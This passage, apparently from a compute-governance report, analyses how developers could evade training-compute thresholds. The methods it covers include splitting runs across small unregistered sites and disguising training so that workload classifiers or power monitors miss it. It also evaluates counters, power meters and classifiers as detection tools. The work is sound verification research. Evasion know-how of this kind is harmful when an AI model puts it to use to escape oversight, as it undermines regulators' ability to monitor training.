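INTELLECT-1, a model with about 10 billion parameters, was trained with this method over the public internet. Its developers used chips on different continents and synchronised them once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues note that early models of this kind scored below others of similar size on benchmarks. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from this, because their developers mainly wanted to show that such runs were possible.

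In May 2026, Rahman identified Covenant-72B as the largest published run based on DiLoCo. The model has 72.7 billion parameters, and training it took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eightieth of the compute for Llama 3.1 405B and less than a twentieth of the European threshold. Chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, so communication took up at most 5.5%. Compression by a factor of 146 caused negligible loss of quality.

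Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, while using substantially fewer training tokens. This is encouraging for training across many sites, but it doesn't show how much quality is lost that way, because data and training techniques had improved since then. A fair test would be to train the same model on the same data twice, once in a single cluster and once across many sites.

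### Rahman's analysis of small sites

A developer could try to avoid oversight by dividing a run among sites too small to report. Rahman built a simulator to estimate how much training could avoid oversight this way, assuming a well-funded developer and a regulator who actively searches for hidden training. Each simulated site has no more computing power than 16 H100s, the registration threshold in an international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025. The chips at such a site would draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home electric car charger, so the site would not stand out in power records. The sites communicate over ordinary internet connections.

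Rahman allows 740 days for training. The limit comes from a formula for when a developer would do better to wait for improved technology:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware performance, software efficiency and spending. At present rates, the longest sensible run is about 4.5 months. The 740-day limit assumes that an international agreement has slowed progress sharply, with hardware performance growing by 6% a year, software efficiency by 50% and spending by 3%.

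The simulator starts from the operations performed and reduces them for two kinds of loss. The first comes from training copies of the model at separate sites. Long gaps between exchanges reduce the total by only about 2% to 10%. More is lost because the copies learn from different data and drift towards different solutions, so their average may be worse than any of them. In most of the simulated runs, this drift alone leaves between 15% and 90% of the useful work. The second loss arises because a small site has too little memory for a large model, so the developer trains a small model for too long.

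Rahman concludes that a developer could exceed every existing or proposed training threshold without operating any reportable cluster. The table gives the estimated hardware cost and, in the last column, the compute an efficient single-site run would need to train a model of the same quality.

| Training threshold | Hardware cost | Equivalent single-site compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues' proposal) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
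| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California's SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

At the European threshold, hardware costs about three times as much as for a centralised run, and the extra cost rises steeply above that threshold. The $3.8 billion run would produce a model equivalent to one trained efficiently with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Better training methods would improve on GPT-4's results for the same compute, but Rahman's claim that evaders could match current frontier models goes further than these figures support. The figures better support the claim that evaders could cross the legal thresholds, because the law counts operations whether or not they were useful.

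The numbers come from a simulation. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments on models with at most 16 billion parameters, using at most 16 copies of the model. The largest simulated runs have up to 250 times as many copies, and no published DiLoCo run has reached 10^24 FLOP. Rahman describes the general conclusion as robust but the exact values above 10^26 FLOP as very uncertain.

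The time limit matters more than Rahman suggests in writing that six-month runs would still exceed the thresholds by wide margins. The $31 million of hardware only just reaches 10^25 in the full 740 days, so in six months it would do about a quarter of that computation. A developer who wanted to reach 10^25 in six months would need at least four times as many chips, which would be harder to buy and run unnoticed.

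### Countermeasures

Rahman proposes that owners register any cluster that exceeds 16 H100s in either computing power or memory (1,280 GB). A later sentence in the paper gives the memory limit as 4,000 GB, apparently by mistake. Thresholds based only on computing power overlook chips with a lot of memory relative to their computing power, which let a small site hold a larger model. According to the simulator, the memory limit would cut the largest model an unregistered site could train from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. Developers would need about five times as many sites for the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run would cost about 50% more.

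Rahman expects little burden on ordinary users because a standard server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory. By Rahman's hardware figures, however, eight of the chips in Nvidia's newer GB200 racks have 1,536 GB and more computing power than 16 H100s. Owners of a single eight-chip server of that generation would therefore have to register it, and regulators would have far more entries to check.

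The next table gives Rahman's ratings of the main countermeasures. They are judgements, not test results.

| Measure | Against private developers | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | High | Low |
| Memory threshold | Medium | Medium |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Limits on internet bandwidth | High | Low |
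| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

Rahman recommends the first four and rejects bandwidth limits because of the extreme burden they would place on everyone else. Rahman rates traffic monitoring lowest because most traffic is encrypted, the volume can be smaller than what an average American household connection carries, and developers can vary its timing. Kryś and colleagues were slightly more hopeful in 2025. They thought data volumes and addresses might expose a run divided among cloud providers if the providers shared information, but the scattered sites Rahman describes don't need a cloud provider.

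When network evidence is this weak, the chips are easier to track. Scher and Thiergart argued in 2024 for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make chips. They suggested that verifiers might have to monitor sites with as few as 5,000 chips, which is about 300 times Rahman's threshold. A registry works well against scattered training because such training is inefficient, so developers must acquire more chips than they would need in a single cluster. A large group of chips that stopped responding to landmarks would also be a warning sign in itself. Older chips without the necessary software would remain a gap for years, particularly since newer methods can combine different types of chip in one run.

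Scattered training also takes more people, any of whom might report it. The Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines collected for export violations, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill does not cover unreported training, but Rahman suggests a parallel scheme that would. Inspectors who find one site may find evidence there of the others. Rahman advises inspectors to visit suspected sites at the same time, because a run based on Decoupled DiLoCo could continue after losing some of its sites.

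## Hardware counters: how much computation was done

Flow records and inventories can show which chips were used in a run and where they were, but not how much of the chips' capacity was used. Estimates from a rental bill have to assume a utilisation, and the correct figure ranged from 14% to 35% across Meta's three Llama 3.1 models. A provider can measure utilisation instead, because chips contain counters, which are circuits that tally events such as clock cycles and bytes moved.

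### What each reading measures

An Nvidia chip consists mainly of identical processing units called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), 108 on the A100 and 132 on the newer H100. Each SM has general-purpose arithmetic cores and tensor cores, which only multiply matrices (grids of numbers). According to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), the tensor cores in an H100 SM can perform 4,096 operations on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, while the general-purpose cores can perform 256 on 32-bit numbers. Tensor cores do nearly all the arithmetic in training, because most of that arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The paper cites an analysis in which matrix multiplication made up 99.8% of the operations in one layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models. Monfared and colleagues more cautiously put the share at over 90% for large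 language models.

The best-known reading is "GPU utilisation", which Nvidia's basic monitoring tool displays for every chip. *Understanding GPU Resource Interference One Level Deeper* (2025) explains that it measures the share of time in which at least one program was running on the chip, not the share of the chip's capacity in use. Nvidia's *Profiling* similarly defines a closely related counter as the fraction of time in which "any portion" of the graphics or compute engines was active. According to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a study of a university cluster, a job that uses only one of an A100's 108 SMs, less than 1% of the chip's arithmetic units, can show 100% utilisation.

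| Reading | What it records | Use in a compute estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of time in which any program was running | Shows when the chip was idle |
| SM activity | Share of time in which SMs had work loaded, averaged over all SMs | Shows how much of the chip was occupied |
| Tensor-core activity | Share of clock cycles in which the tensor cores were active | Main input |
| Clock speed | Cycles per second at the moment of the reading | Converts cycles into time |
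| Memory activity | Share of cycles in which data moved to or from the chip's memory | Can help explain low tensor-core activity |
| Link traffic | Bytes per second exchanged with other chips or the host computer | Shows traffic that the cluster's switches miss |
| Power | Watts drawn | Rough independent check |

SM activity accounts for unused SMs, but it counts an SM as active even while its programs wait for data from memory. Nvidia therefore describes a value of 80% or more as necessary but not sufficient for effective use of the chip. The highest memory activity a chip can reach in practice is about 80%.

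Flow records leave out traffic inside a server or rack, and the link counters could supply part of this missing information. They record how much data each chip sends and receives over the fast internal links, but not which chip is at the other end.

### How often a provider can sample, and at what cost

Nvidia's data-centre monitoring software reads these counters once a second by default and can do so ten times a second. It runs continuously with little overhead but needs administrator rights. Some chips cannot record every counter at once, so the software switches between groups, and at high sampling rates it may return zeros. It returns blanks if someone pauses it to use Nvidia's detailed profiling tools, which need the same hardware. An investigator who treated every zero or blank as idle time would underestimate the computation.

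The H100 and later chips offer similar readings through a newer interface that needs no extra software. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the interface's counters as running continuously, so the average includes short bursts between readings. Wassermann and colleagues saw no conflict with the profiling tools.

Detailed profilers slow jobs too much for routine monitoring. Rahman and Tajdari cite an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300% for one profiler, which would make a job take 13 to 54 times as long. The nine readings they used instead caused no measurable slowdown. These readings include GPU utilisation, clock speed and power, but not tensor-core activity, which a provider would need to make the estimate below.

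### From activity to operations

Pedersen and colleagues multiply tensor-core activity by the clock speed to get the share of peak speed that a chip achieved. Adding this up over every chip and every interval gives the number of operations:

FLOP = sum of A × (f ÷ f_max) × peak FLOP/s × t

Here A is the tensor-core activity in one interval, f is the clock speed, f_max is the tensor cores' maximum clock speed, and t is the interval's length in seconds. The formula includes clock speed because A is a share of cycles, and a slower chip completes fewer cycles per second.

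The H100's peak follows from the same quantities:

132 SMs × 4,096 operations per cycle × 1.83 × 10^9 cycles per second ≈ 989 TFLOP/s

The H100's tensor cores reach only 1,830 megahertz (MHz, million cycles per second) in 16-bit work, although other parts of the chip can run at 1,980 MHz. Using 1,980 MHz for f_max would lower the estimate by about 8%.

Suppose 1,024 H100s train a model for 24 hours in 16-bit arithmetic, with tensor-core activity of 40% and the clock at its maximum.

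- Limit from the hours alone: 1,024 × 86,400 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s ≈ 8.75 × 10^22 FLOP
- Estimate with measured activity: 0.40 × 8.75 × 10^22 ≈ 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP

A chip under heavy load usually runs below its maximum clock speed to limit power and heat. Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 MHz on an H100 doing continuous 16-bit multiplication. At that speed, 40% activity would mean only 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, and an investigator who assumed the maximum clock speed would overestimate the total by 35%. In an example from Nvidia's documentation, a test program kept an A100's tensor cores active for about 93% of cycles but reached only 81% of the chip's peak, at 253 TFLOP/s. The documentation does not give the clock speed, but one 13% below the maximum would explain the difference.

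Combining the two readings takes some care because activity is averaged over an interval, while the clock speed is read at a single moment. Suppose a chip works for 30 seconds at 1,800 MHz with its tensor cores active in half of the cycles, then sits idle for 30 seconds at 345 MHz. Its tensor cores were active in 42% of the minute's cycles, and it achieved 25% of its peak. The formula gives 41% if the clock is read during the busy half and 8% if it is read during the idle half. Frequent readings largely solve the problem. In 50-minute tests, Pedersen and colleagues found that reading the clock every 30 seconds added at most 0.22 percentage points of uncertainty. They advise against longer intervals because the activity counter averages over 30 seconds at most.

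#### Number formats and sparsity

The tensor-core counter records how long the cores were active, but not which number format they used. If the 1,024 chips had worked in 8-bit arithmetic, the same readings would correspond to 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP. Not knowing the format therefore makes the computation estimate uncertain by a factor of two, as it does for an estimate from a rental bill. On Nvidia's GB200, which can also process 4-bit numbers at four times its 16-bit speed, the uncertainty is fourfold. The newer interface separates tensor-core activity into integer, half-precision (16-bit) and double-precision work, but has no separate reading for 8-bit floating-point numbers.

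Many jobs mix formats, and the investigator then needs a weighted peak:

average peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak for that format)

If half of an H100 job's operations use 8-bit numbers and half use 16-bit numbers, the average peak is about 1,319 TFLOP/s. The simple midpoint, 1,484, is too high because the 16-bit half takes twice as long as the 8-bit half. The share of operations at each precision has to come from the developer or from an analysis of the code.

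A change in measured activity can be misleading if the number format is ignored. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training run on 6,144 GB200 chips that at times switched from mixed formats to 16-bit numbers only. Measured utilisation rose after the switch, although each chip performed about as many operations per second as before.

Nvidia's advertised peak for sparse calculations is twice the ordinary peak because it includes the multiplications that the chip skips. To count only the arithmetic a chip carries out, an investigator should use the ordinary peak.

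Tensor-core activity also excludes the work done by the general-purpose cores. On an H100, those cores could add at most about 67 TFLOP/s of 32-bit arithmetic, or 7% of the tensor cores' 16-bit peak.

### How accurate the estimates are

Few published studies compare counter-based estimates with known totals. The fullest comparison is by Pedersen and colleagues at Nvidia, which makes the counters. They ran 3,500 matrix multiplications of random sizes, for five minutes each, on H100 and GB200 chips. Multiplying an M × K matrix by a K × N matrix takes exactly 2 × M × N × K operations, so they knew the true totals. For 16-bit work on the H100, the counters were off by 1.9 percentage points of peak on average, and 96% of the results fell within 5 points. For the other chips and formats, the average error ranged from 0.6 to 3.5 points.

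Most of the errors were overestimates, caused by padding. A chip computes a large matrix in tiles of fixed size and fills any incomplete tile with zeros. If a matrix is 4,100 numbers wide and the tiles are 256 wide, the chip needs 17 tiles and works on 4,352 columns, 6% more than necessary. For large matrices, padding added 2% to 5% on average and about 12% at most. Correcting for it reduced the average error on the H100 to 0.5 points or less. But the correction required profiler data for each multiplication, which a provider monitoring a customer's job would not normally have.

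Pedersen and colleagues also compared the counters with the utilisation reported by the training software for 608 real H100 training jobs from August and September 2025. The software calculates utilisation from the model's design. The averages were almost identical (25.0% from the counters and 25.1% from the software), but the two figures for each job differed by an average of 6.2 percentage points. The table gives results for some of the job sizes. Its last column divides the average difference by the average reported utilisation, which shows roughly how far apart the two estimates of total FLOP would be.

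| Chips in the job | Jobs | Reported utilisation | Average difference | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 23.8% | 12.2 points | 51% |
| 64 | 52 | 23.6% | 2.2 points | 9% |
| 256 | 76 | 20.1% | 9.1 points | 45% |
| 512 | 144 | 23.9% | 3.6 points | 15% |
| 1,024 | 49 | 35.0% | 4.1 points | 12% |
| 2,944 | 33 | 24.0% | 2.6 points | 11% |
| 5,888 | 9 | 13.6% | 1.5 points | 11% |

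For jobs with 768 chips or more, the relative difference was 12% or less, well within the 30% margin the European Commission allows. These jobs are the closest in size to the runs regulators care about. On the 6,144-chip GB200 run, the two figures differed by less than 1 point on average over about 30 days.

Some of the differences came from mistakes in the training software. One group of 288-chip jobs trained a mixture-of-experts model that compressed its data before passing it to the experts. The software's formula assumed uncompressed data, so it reported 54% utilisation for a job where the counters showed 26%. Correcting the formula lowered the software's figure to 18%. A developer relying on the original figure would have reported almost three times the true compute. Comparing that figure with the counters revealed the error without anyone inspecting the model.

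Pedersen and colleagues conclude that large differences consistently came from such mistakes, but their data do not fully support this. Leaving out the 82 affected jobs raised the correlation between the two figures from 0.53 to 0.78, which is the value in their abstract. For about one in six of the remaining jobs, the two figures still differed by more than 10 points, and the paper does not explain why.

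Wassermann and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, checked the newer interface against a detailed profiler by running scientific programs on a single chip. The interface's raw readings for two measures of SM use differed from the profiler's by 28 and 9 points on average. The profiler measures only while a program is running, so the readings should differ somewhat. Correcting for idle time and changes in clock speed reduced the differences to 2.3 and 1.0 points. The comparison did not include tensor-core activity or AI training, so it supports the general method more than the FLOP estimate.

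All of these tests used genuine readings, not ones that an operator had tampered with.

### Operations executed and operations required

Counters record every operation a chip executes, including some that training did not require. The formula 6 × P × D excludes these extra operations.

Recomputation is often the largest source of difference between the software's utilisation figure and the counters'. A chip normally stores the intermediate results (activations) of the forward pass for use in the backward pass. To save memory, developers often discard them and calculate them again later. An ordinary step takes three units of work (one for the forward pass and two for the backward pass), and repeating the whole forward pass raises this to four. Pedersen and colleagues saw the effect in a video model trained on 256 GB200s, where the software reported 26% utilisation and the counters showed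 34%. Including the recomputed work in the software's formula raised its figure to 33%.

Crashes also inflate the count, because a job returns to its last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then, and the counters include both attempts. If each of the 466 interruptions in Meta's Llama 3 run had made Meta repeat 10 minutes of training, the repeated steps would have taken 6% of the 54 days. Time spent waiting for a restart adds almost nothing to the count, because the tensor cores are idle.

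Counting recomputed operations can push a training run over a regulatory threshold. If training a model takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6 × P × D formula and the developer recomputes every forward pass, the chips execute about 1.07 × 10^25. The European Commission's architecture-based formula would put this run below the 10^25 threshold, but its hardware-based formula would put it above if the utilisation figure came from hardware counters. A regulator therefore has to specify which operations count.

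An outside verifier faces a harder problem, because an operator could use recomputation as an excuse to hide other work. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP, but the chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. Recomputing every forward pass once would account for only two-thirds of the excess, so the operator would have to explain the rest.

Baker and colleagues suggest a verifier could assume that nearly all executed operations were required. This would leave little room for undeclared work, but an honest operator who recomputed a lot could not account for all its operations. A rule could instead limit the ratio of executed to required operations. The strictest version would ban recomputation, which they expect would make training substantially less efficient. Inference has no backward pass, so the numbers of executed and required operations are normally equal.

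Another option is to build the counting into protected hardware. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a log that would track the operations used across many chips and record data arriving from outside the cluster, so that a developer could not leave out work done elsewhere. The log would need about 30 megabytes for a million separate sources. The proposal does not choose between performance counters, code scanning and power measurement as the way to count operations.

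### Power as a measure of quantity

Power readings are attractive because a meter outside the chip can take them without relying on the operator's software. A chip's power draw is approximately

power = energy per operation × operations per second + background power

A meter shows only the total energy used. To calculate the number of operations, an investigator also has to know the energy per operation, which varies widely. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on an A100 GPU for 60 combinations of number format, data values and memory use. It ranged from 0.79 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit multiplication of zeros to 19.5 picojoules for 32-bit arithmetic on demanding values.

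Number format had the largest effect on energy, a factor of 13.5. The values being multiplied changed it by a factor of 1.9, because multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. Voltage, which a chip adjusts along with its clock speed, probably changes it by another factor of about 1.5, but Kimpson and colleagues could not control voltage and took that number from device physics.

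Knowing the number format narrows the estimate of how much computation was done, but still leaves a range. In 16-bit arithmetic, the energy per operation ran from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, including background power, so an A100 drawing 300 watts could be performing 137 to 273 TFLOP/s. The range should be narrower for ordinary jobs, because real training data is not all zeros. Background power also varied, from 63 to 96 watts on the idle chip, depending on what the chip had just been doing.

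Moving data also takes energy. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) covers 75,703 jobs on the American supercomputer Perlmutter. For similar amounts of chip time, jobs limited by memory speed tended to use more energy than jobs limited by arithmetic. Wassermann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between power and SM activity on 208 H100s in Aachen. SM activity includes time spent waiting for memory, so power is a good sign that a chip is busy, but the chip may be doing little arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues conclude that power readings alone only weakly constrain the amount of computation if an operator deliberately exploits these variations.

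Accuracy also depends on where the meter is placed. Metering each chip avoids having to subtract the power used by the rest of the site, but Baker and colleagues note that precise per-chip metering may require changing the server's design to put a separate device between every chip and its power supply.

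## Telling training from other work

Hardware counters can show how much computation a group of chips performed, but not whether the work was training, and reporting thresholds apply only to training.

### What sets training apart

Training needs roughly three times as many operations per token as inference because it includes a backward pass. A chip's power draw also drops briefly at the end of each training step, because the weight update reads and rewrites a lot of memory but involves little arithmetic.

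Training steps repeat at nearly regular intervals for weeks. Inference also runs in steps, but their timing is less regular because requests of different lengths keep starting and finishing. Heim and colleagues expected the chips in a large training run to stay about equally busy throughout. A service for users is likely to be busier at some hours than others.

Training also needs more memory than inference. In a common set-up, the parameters, gradients and optimiser state (mainly running averages that guide each update) take 16 bytes per parameter, while inference with 16-bit numbers takes 2. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 112 GB for training and 14 GB for inference. The difference is harder to see on a large cluster. Training Llama 3.1 405B would need about 6.5 terabytes in total, but only 0.4 GB per chip if the developer spread it evenly over 16,384 chips. Serving software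 often reserves most of a chip's memory in advance, so high memory use is weak evidence of training.

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a single fixed measure could tell training from other work. They picked 286 difficult cases of non-training work on an H100 and calculated each one's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved to or from memory. About 35% fell within the range typical of training. An investigator therefore has to look at how readings change over time.

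Early attempts to do this looked promising. The MIT Supercloud dataset, released in 2022, has readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it could tell ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy, although that is a different task from distinguishing training from inference. Heim and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that such results would carry over to commercial clusters. The researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, with more uniform software and data than real customers use, and had covered few types and sizes of cluster. A 5% error rate might also be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

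### Classifying work from built-in readings

Rahman and Tajdari used much more varied hardware. They ran 1,404 jobs on nine Nvidia GPU models, from a laptop chip to servers with eight data-centre chips, and recorded nine built-in readings once a second. 867 jobs trained models and 352 ran inference. The other 185 included physics simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari tried to disguise 421 of the training jobs.

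They divided the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 quantities for each, including average power, how regularly the readings repeated, and how quickly memory use grew at the start. They then classified each window with a random forest, a set of 400 decision trees that each learn from a random sample of the data and then vote.

The forest classified 98.2% of the windows correctly. It recognised 98.9% of those from training jobs and wrongly flagged 3.06% of those from other jobs as training. Rahman and Tajdari present these as results for undisguised work, but the windows come from 1,396 of the 1,404 jobs, so they must include windows from nearly all of the disguised jobs.

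A provider would often have to classify programs it had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by leaving one undisguised program at a time out of the training data, and accuracy on the missing program averaged 97.6%. They also left out one GPU model at a time, and accuracy on undisguised work stayed above 99% for all nine models. A classifier trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

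The jobs averaged less than three minutes, and none used more than one server. Rahman and Tajdari did not test a service with many simultaneous users, which is one of the most common uses of rented clusters.

### Disguised training

In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises to exploit weaknesses in the latest classifier, then retrained it. To measure its performance on an unseen disguise, they trained it on the others and tested it on that one.

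| Round | General class of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection of unseen disguises after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other programs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining earlier disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the disguise across chips | 71–100% | 100% |
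| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected it every time. Its average detection rate for unseen disguises was 92.2%, or 95.2% without the last round. These averages overstate how well it would detect a real evader, who would pick the disguise that works best.

The 43–87% detection rates in the last round come from a replacement classifier that the evader had not seen and that had already been trained on other attacks of the same kind. The evader knew the inner workings of the round 4 classifier, which detected as few as 6% of cases. A verifier whose classifier leaked would therefore have the lower detection rates until it discovered the leak and retrained.

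The lowest figure, 43%, came from a mix of heavy inference and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters. This weakness matters less for rules about very large training runs, because LoRA adjusts an existing model and is poorly suited to training one from scratch, but it would matter a great deal for a rule against modifying a model at all.

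The classifier detected disguises that used several chips at least 99.6% of the time. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to the distinctive traffic between chips. But their nine readings don't include traffic on the fast links between chips, so the classifier could only have detected its indirect effects, such as changes in power. It is unknown whether this advantage extends to thousands of chips, although the regular exchanges in a large run make it plausible.

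### Can energy use settle the question?

Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy is the hardest sign of training to hide. They write that training takes three times as much energy as inference for the same number of tokens, because of the backward pass. An operator can move energy use around or train less, but can't remove the extra work.

The argument depends on knowing the number of tokens. The energy needed to train a model on 1 million tokens could instead be used to process about 3 million tokens of input with the same model, and a power meter would show the same total. A company that runs the serving software can count tokens, but a provider that rents out bare machines usually can't, and an outside verifier may have to rely on the operator's count. Traffic leaving the cluster is not much help either, because a developer may use the generated text internally.

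Inference tokens also differ in how much energy they use. A chip can process a whole prompt at once, but it generates an answer one token at a time and has to read the parameters from memory at each step. A generated token may therefore use much more energy than a prompt token, depending on how many requests the chip handles together. The number format can also change the energy per operation by much more than a factor of three.

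A related calculation by Kimpson and colleagues gives the amount of undeclared work that a power meter could miss. Suppose the operator declares some work, and honest work of that kind could take anywhere from e_min to e_max of energy per operation. If the work actually takes e_min, the operator can spend the difference on something else:

hidden operations ≤ declared operations × (e_max − e_min) ÷ e_hidden

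Here e_hidden is the lowest energy at which the chip can perform a hidden operation. The full formula also allows for uncertainty in background power. Suppose the declared work uses 40% of the chip's capacity, honest operations take 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules each, and hidden ones take 0.8. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 55% of capacity (0.4 × (2.2 − 1.1) ÷ 0.8). Hidden work also has to fit into the chip's spare capacity, which is 60% in this example.

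Using their measurements from an A100, Kimpson and colleagues estimated that hidden work could reach 116% of capacity in the worst case. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than declared work. A schedule designed to match the declared energy hid at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions they considered, which included letting the verifier rerun the declared work. Total energy is therefore useful for checking a detailed declaration, but it can't identify training by itself.

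### How many flags would be wrong?

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags if training is rare. Suppose a provider hosts 1,010 jobs, of which 10 are training, and Rahman and Tajdari's rates apply to whole jobs:

- true flags: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10
- false flags: 1,000 × 0.0306 ≈ 31

Only about one flag in four would be correct. In the researchers' data, 97.4% of flags were correct because about half of the windows came from training. The table shows how the share of correct flags changes if the provider can first rule out some of the other jobs.

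| Training jobs | Other jobs | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 30.6 | 24% |
| 10 | 100 | 9.9 | 3.1 | 76% |
| 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 97% |

Billing records and network layout can rule out many jobs. For example, a job that runs on 16 chips for a week can't come near a reporting threshold, so nobody needs to determine whether it is training.

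The published rates apply to 30-second windows, and a month-long job contains 86,400 of those. If the provider flagged a job after a single suspicious window, and errors were independent, it would flag about 96% of non-training jobs within 50 minutes. It would be better to judge each job by the share of its windows flagged over several days. With independent errors, that share would be about 3% for a non-training job and almost 99% for a training job, so the provider would hardly ever confuse the two.

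In practice, errors probably cluster in certain jobs, because an unusual inference program may look like training in nearly every window while an ordinary one almost never does. If the errors all came from 3% of the honest jobs, the provider would still have about 30 false flags after a month. Rahman and Tajdari do not report error rates for whole jobs, so the true number could be anywhere between these cases. A provider could estimate it by running the classifier for a few months on jobs it already understands.

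### Measuring current from outside the chip

Measuring the electricity supply from outside avoids relying on the operator's software and can catch activity that the chip's own readings miss. On a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the chip's power reading with a meter at the wall socket. The difference, which is the power used by the rest of the computer, was about 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work. It rose to between 180 and 230 watts when some of the disguises kept the main processor busy.

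Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200. They took 10 million samples a second for five seconds at a time, a far higher rate than the chip's built-in readings. The 930 ordinary recordings covered 17 language models and 25 other activities, including idling. For each model, they recorded inference and three forms of training, ten times each.

A random forest using 30 features of the signal separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. Keeping only one sample in 256 barely reduced accuracy, so a verifier could use slower and presumably cheaper equipment.

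The test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because Gargiulo and Kulp made sure every training recording contained at least one complete update, reducing the work per update where necessary. A step in Meta's Llama 3 run took roughly 6 seconds, so a five-second recording of that run could easily have missed the update. Longer recordings should fix this.

They also made 680 recordings of disguised training, using four classes of disguise that slowed training by 28% to 69%. After being trained on three of the classes, the classifier detected at least 99% of training in the fourth, except when the fourth was LoRA mixed with inference, where it detected 48% to 88%. Adding a rule to detect the brief drop in power during an update raised the detection rate for that class to at least 98%.

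Gargiulo and Kulp compare their results with an average of 98.2% for Rahman and Tajdari on unseen disguises. However, 98.2% is Rahman and Tajdari's overall accuracy, and their average on unseen disguises is 92.2%. The external probe still did better on LoRA, though the experiments used different hardware and versions of the disguise.

Kimpson later tested both of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers on new recordings from an H200. The one trained on disguised workloads detected all three runs in which training shared the chip with inference, but it also labelled every window of ordinary prompt processing as training. The one trained without disguised workloads wrongly flagged only 2.4% of prompt processing, but it completely missed one of the three runs. Kimpson used a different model and measuring equipment, so the comparison is not strict, but it suggests that 97% accuracy in one laboratory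 may not hold when the software changes.

### Comparing the current with declared work

Kimpson's own method, published in November 2026, needs no examples of hidden training. The operator declares what a chip will run, and the verifier records the chip's electrical current while it does that work. Later, the verifier looks for current that differs from the recording.

The method uses an isolation forest, which divides the data with random cuts. An unusual window is isolated after only a few cuts, so it gets a high score. Kimpson fitted the forest to recordings of three kinds of declared work: reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson then used separate recordings of text generation and idling to set a threshold that flags about 5% of their windows. The monitor raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows scored above the threshold.

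The data were 23.4 hours of electrical current readings from one H200. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows containing hidden training, across five classes of disguise. On a separate test day, it detected all 188 episodes in which training briefly interrupted inference, typically within 3 seconds. However, an alarm was already active when 47 of those episodes began.

The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for only 28 minutes, so Kimpson's data are consistent with anything up to about six false alarms an hour on a busy chip. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,900 an hour on a cluster of 16,384 chips, so a verifier would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting.

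The recordings of declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference, are the weak point. If inspectors omit a permitted activity, they soon notice, because the monitor raises alarms almost constantly while that activity runs. But if training takes place during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of trouble. Kimpson found that a fairly small amount of training in the reference was enough to hide some runs. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and later test the monitor with known training, including forms that closely resemble the declared work. They also need recordings from several days, because a monitor whose reference came from a few minutes of one session wrongly flagged 29% of text generation on other days.

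An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. The monitor reacted just as strongly to non-AI programs, and to a job that calculated updates and then threw them away. The monitor suits an international agreement under which operators declare all their work, but is much less suited to a commercial cloud, where customers constantly start new programs and have no duty to announce them.

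Kimpson used a model with 168 million parameters on one chip. The disguises did not adapt to the monitor and did not include LoRA mixed with inference, the hardest case in the earlier studies.

### One meter for a whole data centre

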